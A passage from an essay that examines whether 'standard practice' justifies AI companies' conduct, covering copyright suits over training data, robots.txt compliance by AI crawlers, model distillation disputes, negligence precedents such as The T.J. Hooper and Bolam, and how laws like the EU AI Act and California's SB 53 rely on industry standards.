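Anthropic can't easily claim that refraining would have no effect while also believing in a race to the top. If competitors tend to adopt the safeguards it adopts, its restraint does lead others to refrain. If they don't, there is much less reason for its plan to improve the industry by setting an example. It could reply that rivals copy cheap measures and ignore expensive ones. That may well be true, but a pause by a leading developer would be unusual, and could persuade governments to act even if no competitor followed.

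Anthropic's moral case rests mainly on Green's condition that refraining would cause greater harm to others, since the company argues that the world would be less safe if careless developers took the lead. Green illustrates the condition with the Jewish councils in German-occupied areas during the Holocaust. Their members often argued that they had to cooperate with German orders to prevent the Germans from taking control and causing even worse suffering. Green thought that the argument was valid in form, but that its factual claims usually turned out to be tragically mistaken.

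The councils were acting under a murderous occupation, so nothing about their situation or their guilt applies to a technology company. But the example shows how heavily an argument of this kind depends on a prediction about what others would do. Anthropic also has a financial interest in its prediction, because it earns more by continuing to compete. It has promised to publish a comparison with its competitors, which would let outsiders check some of the facts, but it must do so only after deciding that the industry's risk is high and that it will go ahead partly because of its rivals.

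## Training on other people's work without permission

Competitive pressure can at most excuse a company or show that it had no better option. Some people in the AI industry make the stronger claim that the people who published the training data have already given permission. Mustafa Suleyman, the chief executive of Microsoft AI, said this at the Aspen Ideas Festival in June 2024, when an interviewer asked whether AI companies had "effectively stolen the world's IP". He answered that since the 1990s the "social contract" for content on the open web had been that copying it was fair use (SiliconANGLE, 2024). "Anyone can copy it, recreate with it, reproduce with it," he said, and he called such content "freeware".

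Neither term helps him much. Fair use is an exception in American copyright law that allows some uses of protected work without permission, but courts decide case by case whether it applies. Freeware is software that its owner has chosen to let people use for free. The literary scholar Martin Paul Eve (2024) thought the statement showed a "deeply problematic understanding of copyright".

But Suleyman was also making a claim about custom, which could be true even if he misused the legal terms. The custom gives permission only if people really did treat web content as free to copy, and the people who published it accepted copying to train AI.

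### What website owners had accepted

People copied web pages freely long before chatbots. A browser copies every page it displays, and a search engine has to copy pages to index them. In 2006 a federal court in Nevada ruled that Google could show its stored copies of a writer's web pages, partly because he knew how to tell Google not to store them and hadn't done so. That ruling is probably the best legal support for something like Suleyman's social contract.

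Website owners mostly welcomed search engines because they sent visitors. An AI system that answers the question itself may send far fewer. *terms.txt* (2026), a proposal for how AI agents could get consent from websites and pay them, cites a Pew Research Center study of 68,879 Google searches by 900 American adults in March 2025. When Google showed an AI-written summary, people clicked an ordinary result in 8% of visits, compared with 15% when it didn't. They clicked a source cited in the summary in 1% of visits. Pew did not claim that the summaries caused the difference, and the searches that produce them may need less reading. Still, if owners let search engines copy their pages in exchange for visitors, that doesn't mean they agreed to copying that replaces those visits.

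Most owners also had no real chance to object. Someone who put her recipes online in 2005 could hardly have foreseen that a company would use them to train a chatbot. OpenAI did not announce the name of its crawler, the program that collects web pages, until August 2023, when GPT-4 was already on sale. Before then she could not have blocked it by name, so her silence shows very little about what she would have accepted.

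### The file that tells crawlers to stay out

The web also has a custom for refusing, about as old as the one Suleyman described. In 1994 the software engineer Martijn Koster proposed that each site post a text file, robots.txt, stating which automated visitors, or crawlers, may read which pages. A crawler is supposed to check the file first and obey it. A newspaper that wants to appear in search results but doesn't want OpenAI to train on its articles can name GPTBot, OpenAI's crawler, on one line and write "Disallow: /" on the next, which asks it to stay off the whole site. Robots.txt became a formal standard in 2022, but it is still only a request, and a crawler that ignores it can still download the pages.

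Owners began using the file against AI companies once they knew what the companies were collecting. *Consent in Crisis* (2024) used archived copies of websites to track how their rules had changed. According to *terms.txt*, restrictions on AI crawlers covered almost none of the text in major training collections in April 2023. A year later they covered more than 5% of it, and more than a quarter of the text from the most actively maintained sites. The audit counted a site as restricted if it fully blocked at least one of the AI organisations it tracked, so some of these sites still admitted others. Owners also differ in what they want, as GPTBot is the AI crawler that sites most often bar by name and the one they most often explicitly allow.

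Whether a crawler obeys robots.txt depends on who runs it. In *Somesite I Used To Crawl* (2024), researchers monitored their own test websites for six months. Nine AI crawlers visited without being prompted, and seven obeyed robots.txt, including those that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta use to collect data. Bytespider, run by TikTok's owner, ByteDance, fetched the file but did not follow it. The researchers also tested 23 crawlers used by third-party AI assistants, and 20 never requested the file.

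*Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives* (2025) tested different instructions separately. The table gives compliance scores for six crawlers, where 1 means full compliance:

| Crawler | Operator promises to obey? | Slow down | Keep to certain pages | Stay out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazonbot (Amazon) | Yes | 0.97 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| ClaudeBot (Anthropic) | Yes | 0.48 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| GPTBot (OpenAI) | Yes | 0.63 | 0.31 | 1.00 |
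| Applebot (Apple) | Yes | 0.84 | 0.44 | 0.04 |
| PerplexityBot (Perplexity) | No | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.20 |
| Bytespider (ByteDance) | No | 0.40 | 0.00 | 0.03 |

Applebot's low score is odd because the crawler had obeyed in the earlier test. Any program can use Applebot's name, and *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025) mentions research that traced some apparent violations to impostors of this kind.

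Several leading developers therefore stay out when a site tells them to, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that anyone may copy anything on the open web. Search Engine Land's *Microsoft AI CEO* pointed out that Suleyman himself made an exception for websites that explicitly opt out. But opting out only affects later visits. A newspaper that blocked GPTBot in 2024 did not remove its articles from models that OpenAI had already trained. *terms.txt* also cites the internet company Cloudflare's view that a small site may have to choose between allowing AI training and becoming hard to find, and an owner who allows training under those conditions hasn't agreed very freely.

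### What judges made of industry practice

Neither custom covers a book that somebody else put online. A novelist whose work turns up on a pirate site never chose to publish it there and has no robots.txt file to keep crawlers away. Many of the lawsuits over AI training concern such books, and their outcome depends on fair use. American judges weigh four factors: the purpose of the copying, the nature of the work, how much the defendant took, and the effect on the market for the original. Copying is easier to defend if it is "transformative", meaning it serves a new purpose.

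Anthropic downloaded more than seven million copies of books from pirate sites, and later bought millions of printed books, cut off their bindings and scanned them. In *Bartz v. Anthropic PBC*, Judge William Alsup of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled on 23 June 2025 that training Claude on books was highly transformative and therefore fair use, and that scanning the purchased books was also fair use. But he refused to excuse Anthropic for building a permanent library out of pirated copies. He gave no weight to what other AI companies did, and wrote that copyright law contains no "carveout" for them.

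Anthropic settled the claims over pirated books for $1.5 billion. The Rio Times' *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (2026) puts this at about $3,000 per work before fees and costs, which implies roughly 500,000 works. The court gave final approval on 20 July 2026. The settlement covers only conduct up to 25 August 2025 and excludes what Claude writes.

Two days after Alsup's ruling, Judge Vince Chhabria decided *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (2025) in the same court. Meta had first tried to license books, and its head of generative AI had discussed spending up to $100 million. When the talks went badly, the company took the question to its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, and then trained on copies from a pirate library.

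Chhabria began by observing that AI companies had been "unable to resist the temptation" to train on protected works without permission or payment. He treated this as the conduct in dispute, not as a defence, and thought it would be illegal in most cases. Meta won because the thirteen authors suing it had offered almost no evidence that its models would flood the market with competing books, and the ruling applies only to those authors.

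A company's argument that everyone copies can count against it under the fourth factor, because courts consider what would happen to the market for the original if conduct like the defendant's became widespread. One company's copying of a little-known romance novel might barely affect the novelist's sales. But if every AI company copies romance novels and their customers generate thousands of new ones, she may struggle to find readers.

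That depends on whether competition from new books counts as harm. Alsup thought it didn't, because teaching schoolchildren to write well would also produce competing books. Chhabria replied that teaching children is "not remotely like" building a product that lets one person generate countless competing works. Chhabria's argument seems stronger, since the factor is supposed to measure the size of the effect on authors.

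On 29 September 2026 the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, issued the first appellate ruling on whether AI training is fair use. ROSS Intelligence, a start-up, wanted to build a rival to the legal database Westlaw. According to The Legal 500's *AI Training And Fair Use After The First Appellate Ruling* (2026), Westlaw's owner, Thomson Reuters, refused it a licence. ROSS then trained its search tool on material made from Westlaw's headnotes, which are editors' short summaries of points of law. The court held that this was not fair use. ROSS could have used the judges' opinions, which are free to copy, but the headnotes were more convenient. National Law Review's *First Federal Appellate Fair Use Ruling on AI Training* quotes the court as saying that, "unlike necessity, ease is not a justification for copying."

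The court distinguished ROSS's tool from AI that writes new text, so the ruling doesn't settle the chatbot cases. OpenAI asked a New York court on 4 September 2026 to rule that its training was fair use, and the request was still pending in early November.

In the ROSS case, the court counted damage to a "rapidly developing" market for licensing headnotes as training data, so evidence that paying for such data is industry practice can count against a company that didn't pay. Alsup and Chhabria had both refused to count lost licence fees for training. Chhabria thought the argument circular, because a copyright owner can always say that she would have charged for whatever the defendant did. Baker Botts' *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) suggests that the rulings may be consistent if licensing evidence matters only when the copying isn't transformative.

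### Rothman's criteria for custom

The ROSS ruling fits a pattern that Rothman described in *The Questionable Use of Custom in Intellectual Property* (2007). When American courts considered custom in such cases, they nearly always used it against the copier, and only rarely as a possible defence. In one case, a television comedy showed an artist's poster in the background for less than thirty seconds. The court rejected the producers' fair use defence partly because film and television companies customarily paid to use such artwork.

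Rothman thought this was a mistake. Companies often pay for licences they may not need, because a licence is cheaper than a lawsuit. If courts then treat the payments as evidence that a licence is necessary, copyright expands without anyone deciding that it should. In the same way, an AI developer that pays one newspaper to avoid being sued may strengthen the next newspaper's case against it.

She proposed six criteria for deciding how much weight a custom deserves. Suleyman's does badly on most of them:

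| Criterion | A custom deserves most weight if | Suleyman's custom |
|---|---|---|
| Certainty | It is clear, long-standing and generally recognised | Many owners deny it or refuse AI crawlers |
| Motivation | People adopted it because they thought it fair | Some early web users valued sharing, but AI companies needed data |
| Representativeness | Owners and users, large and small, helped to shape it | There is no sign that owners agreed to its use for AI |
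| Against whom | It binds only those who took part in it | It would bind every author on the open web |
| For what purpose | It shows only what people generally do | It is supposed to show that copying is allowed |
| Implications | It balances the interests of everyone affected | It would leave owners few rights over what they post |

In Rothman's view, a custom that scores zero on even one criterion should generally be given no weight. She allowed two main exceptions: customs that amount to an agreement between parties who deal directly with each other, and evidence used only to show what people in an industry do. Suleyman's custom fits neither. It resembles her example of swapping music online. If that became customary and custom decided the law, musicians would lose all rights over digital copies.

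Rothman argued that customs developed by users alone are likely to be just as unbalanced as those developed by owners alone. She criticised guidelines that documentary makers had written for themselves about using other people's work, because hardly any of the people whose work they wanted to use had helped write them.

The legal scholar Richard Epstein, who has defended custom in many tort and contract settings, accepted only some of Rothman's points. In *Why Custom Cannot Save Copyright's Fair Use Defense*, Rothman (2008) replied that a custom can suit particular parties and still be a bad rule for everyone. She argued that good customs are less likely to develop when some parties are much more powerful than others and few of them deal with each other repeatedly. That describes AI training well. A regular supplier may stop selling to a fish merchant who cheats him, but a blogger whose posts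 are copied by a crawler has no dealings with the developer to end.

Robots.txt does better on Rothman's criteria because it is clear, old and written down. But it would be risky to conclude that a site without such a file has agreed to everything, because courts could then treat owners who have never heard of robots.txt as if they had permitted more than they did. Rothman had a similar worry about Creative Commons, a set of standard licences that authors can use to share their work. She feared that courts might come to treat authors who didn't use the licences as if they had forbidden more than they did.

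### When the copied work is a model

AI companies also produce text that others want to train on. On 8 September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique in talks that July, according to Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026). An unnamed American official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

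The officials' reply is true of developers distilling their own models, but the accusation is about distilling someone else's. Anthropic's terms, like OpenAI's, restrict customers from using its models' outputs to build competitors. Even if many companies ignore such terms, as Musk's testimony suggests, the defence fails for much the same reason as Suleyman's, because the people copying are using their own habits to justify taking what others have refused to let them use.

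### Who accepts the custom when it applies to them

People who appeal to a custom can be tested by whether they accept it when someone copies their own work. Objecting makes them hypocritical but doesn't prove them wrong. It especially weakens a claim that the custom gives them permission, because permission requires the people affected to have accepted the practice, and they are among those people.

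A writer at OSnews responded to Suleyman by pointing to material that Microsoft publishes on the open web. If anyone may copy and reproduce such material, a competitor could republish Microsoft's manuals. Microsoft's terms of use have long forbidden that sort of copying, so the company doesn't appear to accept Suleyman's social contract either.

OpenAI and Anthropic have a better answer, because their legal defence rests on fair use, not custom. But the argument that persuaded Alsup could also help a distiller. He compared training a model to a person learning from books, and held that authors can't stop someone who has properly acquired a book from learning from it. A company that pays for a model's answers and trains on them could say it is learning too. Copyright gives OpenAI and Anthropic little help, since American law generally doesn't protect text that has no human author. Their main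 complaint is that the customer agreed not to use the answers in this way.

But many websites have terms that forbid scraping, and others refuse crawlers through robots.txt. If a written refusal should stop a distiller, it should presumably stop a crawler too. In the tests, GPTBot and ClaudeBot stayed out when sites told them to, so OpenAI and Anthropic can say that they now respect at least this kind of refusal. What they collected before owners knew how to refuse is harder to defend, and Anthropic's use of pirated books is harder still. At a hearing in the *Bartz* case, Anthropic said that "you can't just bless yourself" by claiming a research purpose and then take any textbook you want. Alsup quoted the remark when he ruled against the company.

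Among the Chinese companies, DeepSeek can pass the test because it released its R1 model in January 2025 under a licence that lets anyone distil it. That makes DeepSeek consistent, but it doesn't give the company permission to distil OpenAI's models. The Chinese officials would pass only if they also accepted American companies distilling Chinese models whose owners had forbidden it.

A version of the test applies to authors too. They learned to write partly by reading other authors, and few would agree to pay each time they drew on a book they had read. They can reply, as Chhabria did, that no human reader can turn what she has learned into thousands of competing books. They can also reply that they or their libraries usually paid for the books. Authors can make both replies consistently, but the second doesn't apply to a company that buys each book before training on it.

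### Reasons to treat scraping and distillation differently

The best reason to judge distillation more harshly than web crawling is that the distiller usually promised not to do it. A company that opens an account with OpenAI accepts its terms, whereas a company that crawls millions of sites does so without agreeing to anything. This also fits Rothman's exception for parties who deal directly with each other. If the company opened its accounts under false names to avoid detection, it has also deceived OpenAI.

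The distilled model is also a closer substitute for what was copied. Few people would use Claude instead of reading a particular novel, but many would use a cheaper chatbot that answers nearly as well as Claude. The court in the ROSS case objected strongly to copying in order to replace the original. If the distilled model lacks safeguards, as Anthropic has warned it might, it could harm outsiders too.

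There are also good reasons to judge scraping more harshly than distillation. Distillers usually pay the ordinary price for the answers they train on, while most people whose websites AI companies scraped received nothing. OpenAI could write its terms before it sold any answers, and it can close suspicious accounts, but most website owners learned about AI training only after it had happened. Authors own the copyright in what they write, which gives them a claim against anyone who copies it, while OpenAI's terms bind only those who accept them.

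These differences don't all favour one side, so it would be hard to defend a general rule that scraping is fine and distillation is theft, or the reverse. The details of each case matter more. A company has a strong claim to permission if it scrapes only sites that have knowingly agreed, or distils a model whose licence allows it. It has no such claim if it downloads pirated books or lies about who it is to get a rival's answers. Whether the owner agreed doesn't depend on how many other companies do the same.

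## Industry custom in negligence law and AI regulation

In the copyright cases over AI training, judges gave little weight to industry practice as a defence. Custom usually matters more in injury cases, where a jury can hear that a company took the same precautions as its competitors and may well find that persuasive. In most fields, though, the court can still decide that the whole industry was careless.

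Most of these cases fall under negligence, the general law on causing harm through carelessness. An injured person normally has to show that the defendant owed her a duty to take care, fell below the standard of care, and injured her as a result. The standard of care is the level of caution the law demands, usually that of a reasonable person in the defendant's position. In the English case *Vaughan v. Menlove* (1837), neighbours warned a man that his haystack might catch fire. It did, and the fire destroyed nearby cottages. He argued that he had followed his own best judgement, but the court judged him by what a prudent person would have done.

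In a negligence case, an injured person may use industry custom to show that a precaution was practical, since other companies took it. A defendant may use custom to show that they were as careful as anyone else, which is the legal version of "it is standard practice".

### The tugs without working radios

The best-known American case on industry custom, *The T.J. Hooper*, concerns two tugs, the *T.J. Hooper* and the *Montrose*. According to the trial judge (Coxe, 1931), they left Virginia on 7 March 1928, each towing three barges of coal up the Atlantic coast. Around midnight on 8 March they passed the Delaware Breakwater, where they could have sheltered. The next day they met a gale off New Jersey, and the last barge behind each tug sank, but the crews survived.

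The government broadcast weather forecasts by radio twice a day. Four other tugs had left Virginia the same afternoon with three loaded barges each, and all four sheltered behind the breakwater. The three of their captains who testified had all heard the forecasts. The only radios on the *Hooper* and the *Montrose* belonged to their captains, and neither worked properly. The captain of the *Montrose* admitted that he would certainly have sheltered if he had heard the forecasts.

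The owners of the lost barges and coal argued that the tugs should have had working radios. No statute required this, because the law on ships' radios applied only to steamers with fifty or more people. But one captain testified that 90% of the tugs on the coast carried radios. Coxe concluded that carrying one was "almost a universal practice", so the tug owner had a duty to supply a set that worked. The tug owner lost partly because it had fallen behind industry custom.

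On appeal in *The T.J. Hooper*, Learned Hand (1932) also ruled against the tug owner, but gave nearly the opposite account of what was customary. He wrote that only one company supplied its tugs with radios, that the rest relied on their crews, and that there was "no custom at all".

Both judges could have been right about the facts, because they were counting different things. Coxe counted tugs with a radio on board, whoever owned the radio, while Hand counted companies that provided one. Whether the practice was standard depended on how one described it, as with Elon Musk's remarks about distilling and validating models. The 90% figure came from a single witness, although he was testifying for the tug owner and had no obvious reason to exaggerate it.

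Hand then asked whether the tug owner could defend itself by pointing out that most companies did not supply radios. He accepted that the usual level of care is reasonable in most cases. But a whole trade, he wrote, may have "unduly lagged" in adopting new devices, and "courts must in the end say what is required". Some precautions are so important that a defendant has no excuse for omitting them, even if everyone else does. A radio was cheap and fairly reliable, and a tug pulling half a mile of heavy barges had little room to manoeuvre once a storm arrived.

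Judge Learned Hand didn't need his famous rule to decide The T.J. Hooper. Some tug owners had thought radios necessary, so he could simply hold that "they were right, and the others too slack". The rule covers a harder situation, in which nobody in the industry takes the precaution. A judge then can't point to more careful competitors to show that the precaution works in practice, and has to rely on other evidence.

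### Holmes's rule and Hand's formula

Hand cited several earlier cases, including *Texas & Pacific Railway v. Behymer*, which the US Supreme Court decided in 1903. A railway worker had climbed onto icy freight cars to release the brakes. The train jerked, his trousers caught on a nail, and he fell. The railway argued that it had handled the cars in the usual way. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote that "what usually is done may be evidence of what ought to be done", but that reasonable prudence sets the standard, whether or not people usually meet it.

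Holmes's rule treats custom as evidence about how much care is reasonable, much as Bayes' rule would.

In 1947 Hand suggested a way to judge a precaution without counting who takes it. The case, *United States v. Carroll Towing*, was about another barge. A defendant is negligent, he proposed, if it leaves out a precaution and

B < P × L

where B is the burden of the precaution, P is the probability of the accident it would prevent, and L is the loss if the accident happens. Suppose a working radio costs a tug owner $200 a year and removes a 1% yearly chance of losing a barge and its coal, together worth $50,000. The expected loss is $500 a year, so going without a radio is careless even if every other owner does. If the chance were only 0.1%, the expected loss would be $50, and an owner could reasonably do without a radio even if most others had one.

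Courts seldom have such figures, which is one reason they consider evidence of custom. If most owners go without radios even though they would have to pay for a lost barge, perhaps the radios break down more often than an outsider would think. Nobody has good estimates of P for the worst risks from AI, and custom can't supply them, because the companies have no past catastrophes to learn from either.

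### Why doctors are judged by other doctors

In medicine, professional custom often nearly decides a negligence case. The leading English decision is *Bolam v. Friern Hospital Management Committee* (1957). John Bolam had received electroconvulsive therapy, which causes a seizure, without a drug to relax his muscles, and the convulsions broke his hips. Doctors disagreed about whether to use such drugs, which carried a small risk of death. The judge told the jury that a doctor is not negligent if he follows a practice that a responsible body of doctors accepts as proper, even if other doctors disagree. The jury found for the hospital.

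This test is more generous to doctors than a rule based on what most doctors do, because the support of a respectable minority is enough. The House of Lords narrowed it slightly in *Bolitho v. City and Hackney Health Authority* (1997). A two-year-old boy suffered brain damage after a doctor failed to come when he had trouble breathing. The experts disagreed about whether a competent doctor who had come would have put a tube into his airway. The Lords held that a judge may reject a body of professional opinion if it can't withstand logical analysis, though they expected this to be rare. They accepted the defence experts' reasoning, and the family lost. Since 2015, British courts have also required doctors to warn patients of risks that a reasonable patient would think important, whatever other doctors do.

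American courts have traditionally deferred to medical custom too. The best-known exception is *Helling v. Carey* (1974). Barbara Helling had seen the same eye doctors for about nine years before they tested her for glaucoma, at age 32. By then she had permanently lost much of her sight. Eye doctors did not routinely test people under 40, because only about one in 25,000 of them had the disease. The Washington Supreme Court cited Holmes and Hand and held the doctors negligent because the test was simple, cheap and harmless.

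The court's reasoning left out the burden of false positives. Suppose, to use invented figures, that the test costs $4 and wrongly suggests glaucoma in 2% of healthy patients. Finding one case among 25,000 patients would then cost $100,000, which may be worth paying to save someone's sight. But doctors would also alarm about 500 healthy people for each case they found, and would have to examine them all again. A judge can in this way underestimate the burden of a precaution that looks harmless.

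Washington's legislature tried to restore the professional standard the following year, and few courts elsewhere followed *Helling*. Deference to medical custom has weakened in other ways, though. By 2000 the legal scholar Philip Peters counted about a dozen states whose courts had expressly refused to be bound by it.

The usual argument for deferring to medical custom is that judges and juries know too little medicine to choose between competent doctors. Doctors also need a licence, which they can lose. But neither point is much evidence that a customary treatment works, as the heart-rhythm drugs in the CAST trial show. A cardiologist who prescribed them in 1986 was following respected colleagues, so it would have been unfair to call him careless, even though the drugs were killing patients.

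### Epstein's defence of custom

Richard Epstein thought Hand had given courts too much freedom to overrule an industry's customs. In *The Path to The T.J. Hooper* (1992), he argued that courts should generally accept custom when the person at risk has a contract with the person taking the precautions.

Suppose again that a radio costs a tug owner $200 a year and saves the owner's customers $500 a year in lost barges and coal. If the owner installed one and charged the customers $300 a year more, the owner would gain $100 a year and the customers would gain $200. If tug owners and their customers make no such bargain for years, the radio may be worth less than it seems. People in the trade may be better placed to assess its worth than a judge, who usually hears about one disastrous voyage, because they know about thousands of ordinary ones.

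The *Hooper* case was partly a dispute of this kind, because the owner of the barges had hired the tugs. Epstein's argument would give custom considerable weight there if the two courts had agreed on what the custom was. The argument gives less support to a custom that has had little time to develop, because owners who had not yet fitted a recent invention might simply not have got round to it.

Now suppose a barge breaks loose in a storm and sinks a stranger's fishing boat. The fisherman had no contract with the tug owner and no chance to pay for a radio. The tug owner and its customers may have settled on a level of care that suits them because it leaves out his losses. Epstein accepted that the case for custom is much weaker when the victims are strangers.

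The same distinction is useful for AI. A bank that buys a model to draft reports can test it, negotiate the contract and change suppliers. If banks commonly accept a model that makes some arithmetic mistakes and check its figures by hand, that is decent evidence that the arrangement suits both sides. Someone who clicks "accept" on a chatbot's terms has much less bargaining power and probably doesn't know what tests the developer ran.

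If a criminal uses a developer's model to break into a hospital's computers, the hospital has no bargain with the developer. What AI companies usually do to prevent such attacks reflects the cost of safeguards to them and their customers, and is little evidence of what hospitals would have wanted. The safety frameworks of AI developers are largely about dangers like this, including cyberattacks and biological weapons. These are the risks that worry people most, and Epstein's argument helps AI companies least with them, though it is probably the best general defence of custom.

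### What courts did in 107 technology cases

Courts have not yet said much about industry custom in AI, but they have often considered custom in cases about other machines. For *An Initial Assessment of Standards in Technology Tort Litigation*, Hurwitz and Lu (2026) searched the legal database Westlaw for decisions that discussed industry standards and liability, and identified 107 as relevant. Their definition of "standards" included customs, company policies and regulations as well as formal standards.

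Hurwitz and Lu found that compliance with a standard is "almost never conclusive", and that noncompliance alone rarely makes a defendant liable. Judges were often less concerned with whether a standard defined reasonable care than with whether the jury should hear about it, because jurors might mistake an official-looking document for the law.

The sample is not comprehensive, and Hurwitz and Lu don't treat it as a basis for statistics. They also used ChatGPT to look for patterns in their case summaries and to write first drafts of the survey and the discussion of AI, which Hurwitz then revised. Elsewhere, the article contains at least one error, attributing to Hand's opinion the phrase "collective and cumulative learning", which doesn't appear there. The article is therefore a better guide to the general pattern, which agrees with what Holmes and Hand laid down, than to the details of any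 one case.

Several of the cases show what a standard can and can't prove:

- **What people knew.** A Mississippi court refused to treat an electrical standard published in 1975 as proof of what the industry had known in 1974.
- **What was possible.** A federal appeals court let an injured person use a later standard to show that a safer design had been feasible. An AI company that adds a safeguard after an accident may face a similar argument.
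- **Who had to comply.** Some courts excluded workplace safety rules from cases against manufacturers, because the rules were addressed to employers.

Custom can also matter less in claims about defective products, because some forms of product liability don't depend on whether the maker was careless. In 2023, Pennsylvania's highest court held that manufacturers may not use compliance with industry standards to defend a design in such cases. It reasoned that the jury should be judging the product, and this evidence concerns the manufacturer's conduct. Other states allow the evidence. Courts have not settled whether an AI model is a product or a service, so in some places the answer could decide whether a developer can mention standard practice at all.

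Following a standard does sometimes protect a company. Federal safety rules sometimes override state injury law, and some state statutes require courts to presume that a product is safe if it complies. A Texas statute creates such a presumption for cars that meet federal safety standards, but an injured person can defeat it by showing that the standards were inadequate to protect the public.

### Tesla and Character.AI

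Hurwitz and Lu use lawsuits against Tesla to show how a technical standard can be used in an AI case. In *Benavides v. Tesla*, a suit over a crash involving Tesla's driver-assistance system, the company wanted to cite SAE J3016, which sorts driving automation into levels. At level 2, a human driver must supervise the car constantly. The plaintiffs asked the court to exclude the standard, but the judge let Tesla use it. In August 2025 the jury nevertheless ordered Tesla to pay more than $240 million.

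The verdict shows that a recognised label won't necessarily protect a company. It doesn't show that a jury rejected an industry safety standard, because SAE J3016 classifies systems without setting safety requirements. In a separate class action, the J3016 vocabulary could help customers argue that the name "Full Self-Driving" amounted to a promise of more than a level 2 system.

There was less industry custom to cite in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a suit over the suicide of a teenager who had formed a close relationship with a chatbot on Character.AI. In May 2025 the court let the main claims go ahead. Hurwitz and Lu ask what industry practice means when the industry is young and a few companies may set it. The court did not answer that question, because the parties settled in January 2026. If AI companies keep settling the cases they might lose, judges will have few chances to decide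 whether the industry's customs are good enough.

### Negligence or a professional standard

Legal scholars disagree about whether negligence is the right law for AI. Many favour strict liability, under which a developer would pay for certain harms however careful it had been. Industry custom would then be largely irrelevant. Ramakrishnan's 2026 article *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* gives a qualified defence of negligence for companies that develop general-purpose models.

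One of his reasons is that a model can benefit people who never pay the developer. A model that finds flaws in software may help criminals, but it may also help many more people defend their systems. A developer that had to pay for every attack, and earned nothing from most of the defence, might hold back a model that does more good than harm. Negligence law lets a court weigh the benefits as well as the harms. It also covers risks that product liability may miss, such as a company using a dangerous model internally or failing to protect it from theft.

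Ramakrishnan would still change negligence law. He would let a jury infer carelessness from the malfunction alone if a model clearly malfunctions, for example by encouraging a user to kill himself. The injured person wouldn't have to identify the precaution the developer left out. Custom would be less useful as a defence, because the case would not depend on comparing the developer with its competitors. The developer could still argue that it had done everything a careful company would do, and the jury could consider that.

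He also warns that liability can discourage developers from investigating risks and publishing what they find, because the results may help someone sue them. If every company avoids a test for fear of the results, not running it could become standard practice, and each company could then cite the others in its defence. Partly for this reason, Ramakrishnan thinks lawsuits are not enough and calls for regulation that applies before anyone is hurt.

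In *AI Malpractice* (2024), the legal scholar Bryan Choi asked whether AI developers should be held to a professional standard, as doctors are. A professional standard suits work that society needs but that competent experts disagree about how to do, because a judge who took one side would punish people for reasonable choices. But it also requires a profession with recognisable norms. If the field has few norms, an expert witness may have little to report except what her own employer does.

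Choi concluded that strict liability is more suitable for now, partly because society doesn't yet depend on AI as it does on medicine. As AI becomes part of ordinary life, he would apply the professional standard to questions that experts still dispute, and ordinary reasonable care where they agree. Chinmayi Sharma would instead make AI engineering a profession, by licensing engineers and having them develop and enforce standards.

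Hurwitz and Lu doubt that courts will give AI developers the deference that doctors receive, because AI engineers do not belong to a licensed profession that can discipline its members. Applying *Bolam* to AI is also a problem because a handful of companies employ many of the leading experts. The "responsible body" of opinion supporting a practice could therefore consist of the defendant's own staff and those of one or two competitors. *Bolitho*'s requirement that the opinion withstand logical analysis would then matter much more than it does in medicine.

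### How statutes borrow industry standards

Legislators face a similar shortage of norms, and often respond by referring to standards that someone else will write. The most direct example is Article 40 of the European Union's AI Act, under which a company that follows a "harmonised standard" is presumed to meet the requirements of the Act that the standard covers. European standards bodies draft these standards at the European Commission's request, and the presumption applies only once the Commission has published a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal. Following ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard on managing AI systems, creates no such presumption unless the EU adopts it in this way.

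The presumption gives companies more certainty and leaves a regulator who suspects a problem with more to prove. But it concerns compliance with the Act, and Hurwitz and Lu point out that its effect on a claim for compensation will depend on each country's law.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, draws on industry custom more loosely. It requires large developers of frontier models, the most advanced general-purpose ones, to publish a safety framework. The framework must describe how the developer incorporates national and international standards and "industry-consensus best practices". The law doesn't list those practices or set a minimum standard for them, so a developer can comply by describing how it follows the industry's consensus, even if that consensus is weak.

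The law is stricter once a developer has published its framework, and a developer that breaks its own framework can face a penalty of up to $1 million. The framework could also become evidence in a negligence case. Hurwitz and Lu mention a decision that treated a company's departure from its own safety practice as evidence of negligence. These risks give companies a reason to keep their commitments, but also to commit to less.

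Requiring outside audits wouldn't solve this by itself, because an auditor can only check a company against a set of requirements. If those requirements describe only what every company already does, every company will pass.

### When the regulated companies write the standard

An industry's custom can become the legal standard by which the industry is judged. Suppose AI companies usually spend two weeks testing a model for dangerous abilities, because their release schedules leave no more time. Their employees, who know the most about such tests, help to write a standard that requires two weeks of testing. Legislators then make following that standard proof of compliance with the law. A company whose model causes harm can now say that it complied with the law and that the law reflects the judgement of experts, even though nobody had to show that two weeks is long enough.

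Companies already have considerable influence over AI standards. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry-supported group, says its main aims include identifying best practices and helping to develop standards. In 2025 the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory reported that more than half of the 143 members of the European committee drafting standards for the AI Act worked for companies or consultancies.

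Excluding AI developers from writing standards would be a mistake, because outsiders who have never trained a large model could easily write rules that are impossible to follow or miss the main danger. Writing down a practice also exposes it to criticism, which is an improvement on a custom that nobody has had to explain. But developers are then judged by standards they helped write, and this circularity becomes a problem when the law treats the resulting document as independent evidence that the practice is safe.

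Courts have some ways to question the standard itself. In a Wisconsin case that Hurwitz and Lu describe, the record raised doubts about whether the committee behind a voluntary standard had represented a broad cross-section of interests. Texas's presumption for cars goes further, because an injured person can defeat it by showing that the standard was inadequate, though the burden of showing this falls on her. The EU's safeguard comes earlier, since the Commission can decline to publish a standard or, in some circumstances, write its own specifications. SB 53 has no comparable check on what the industry's consensus contains.

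### What the current custom contains

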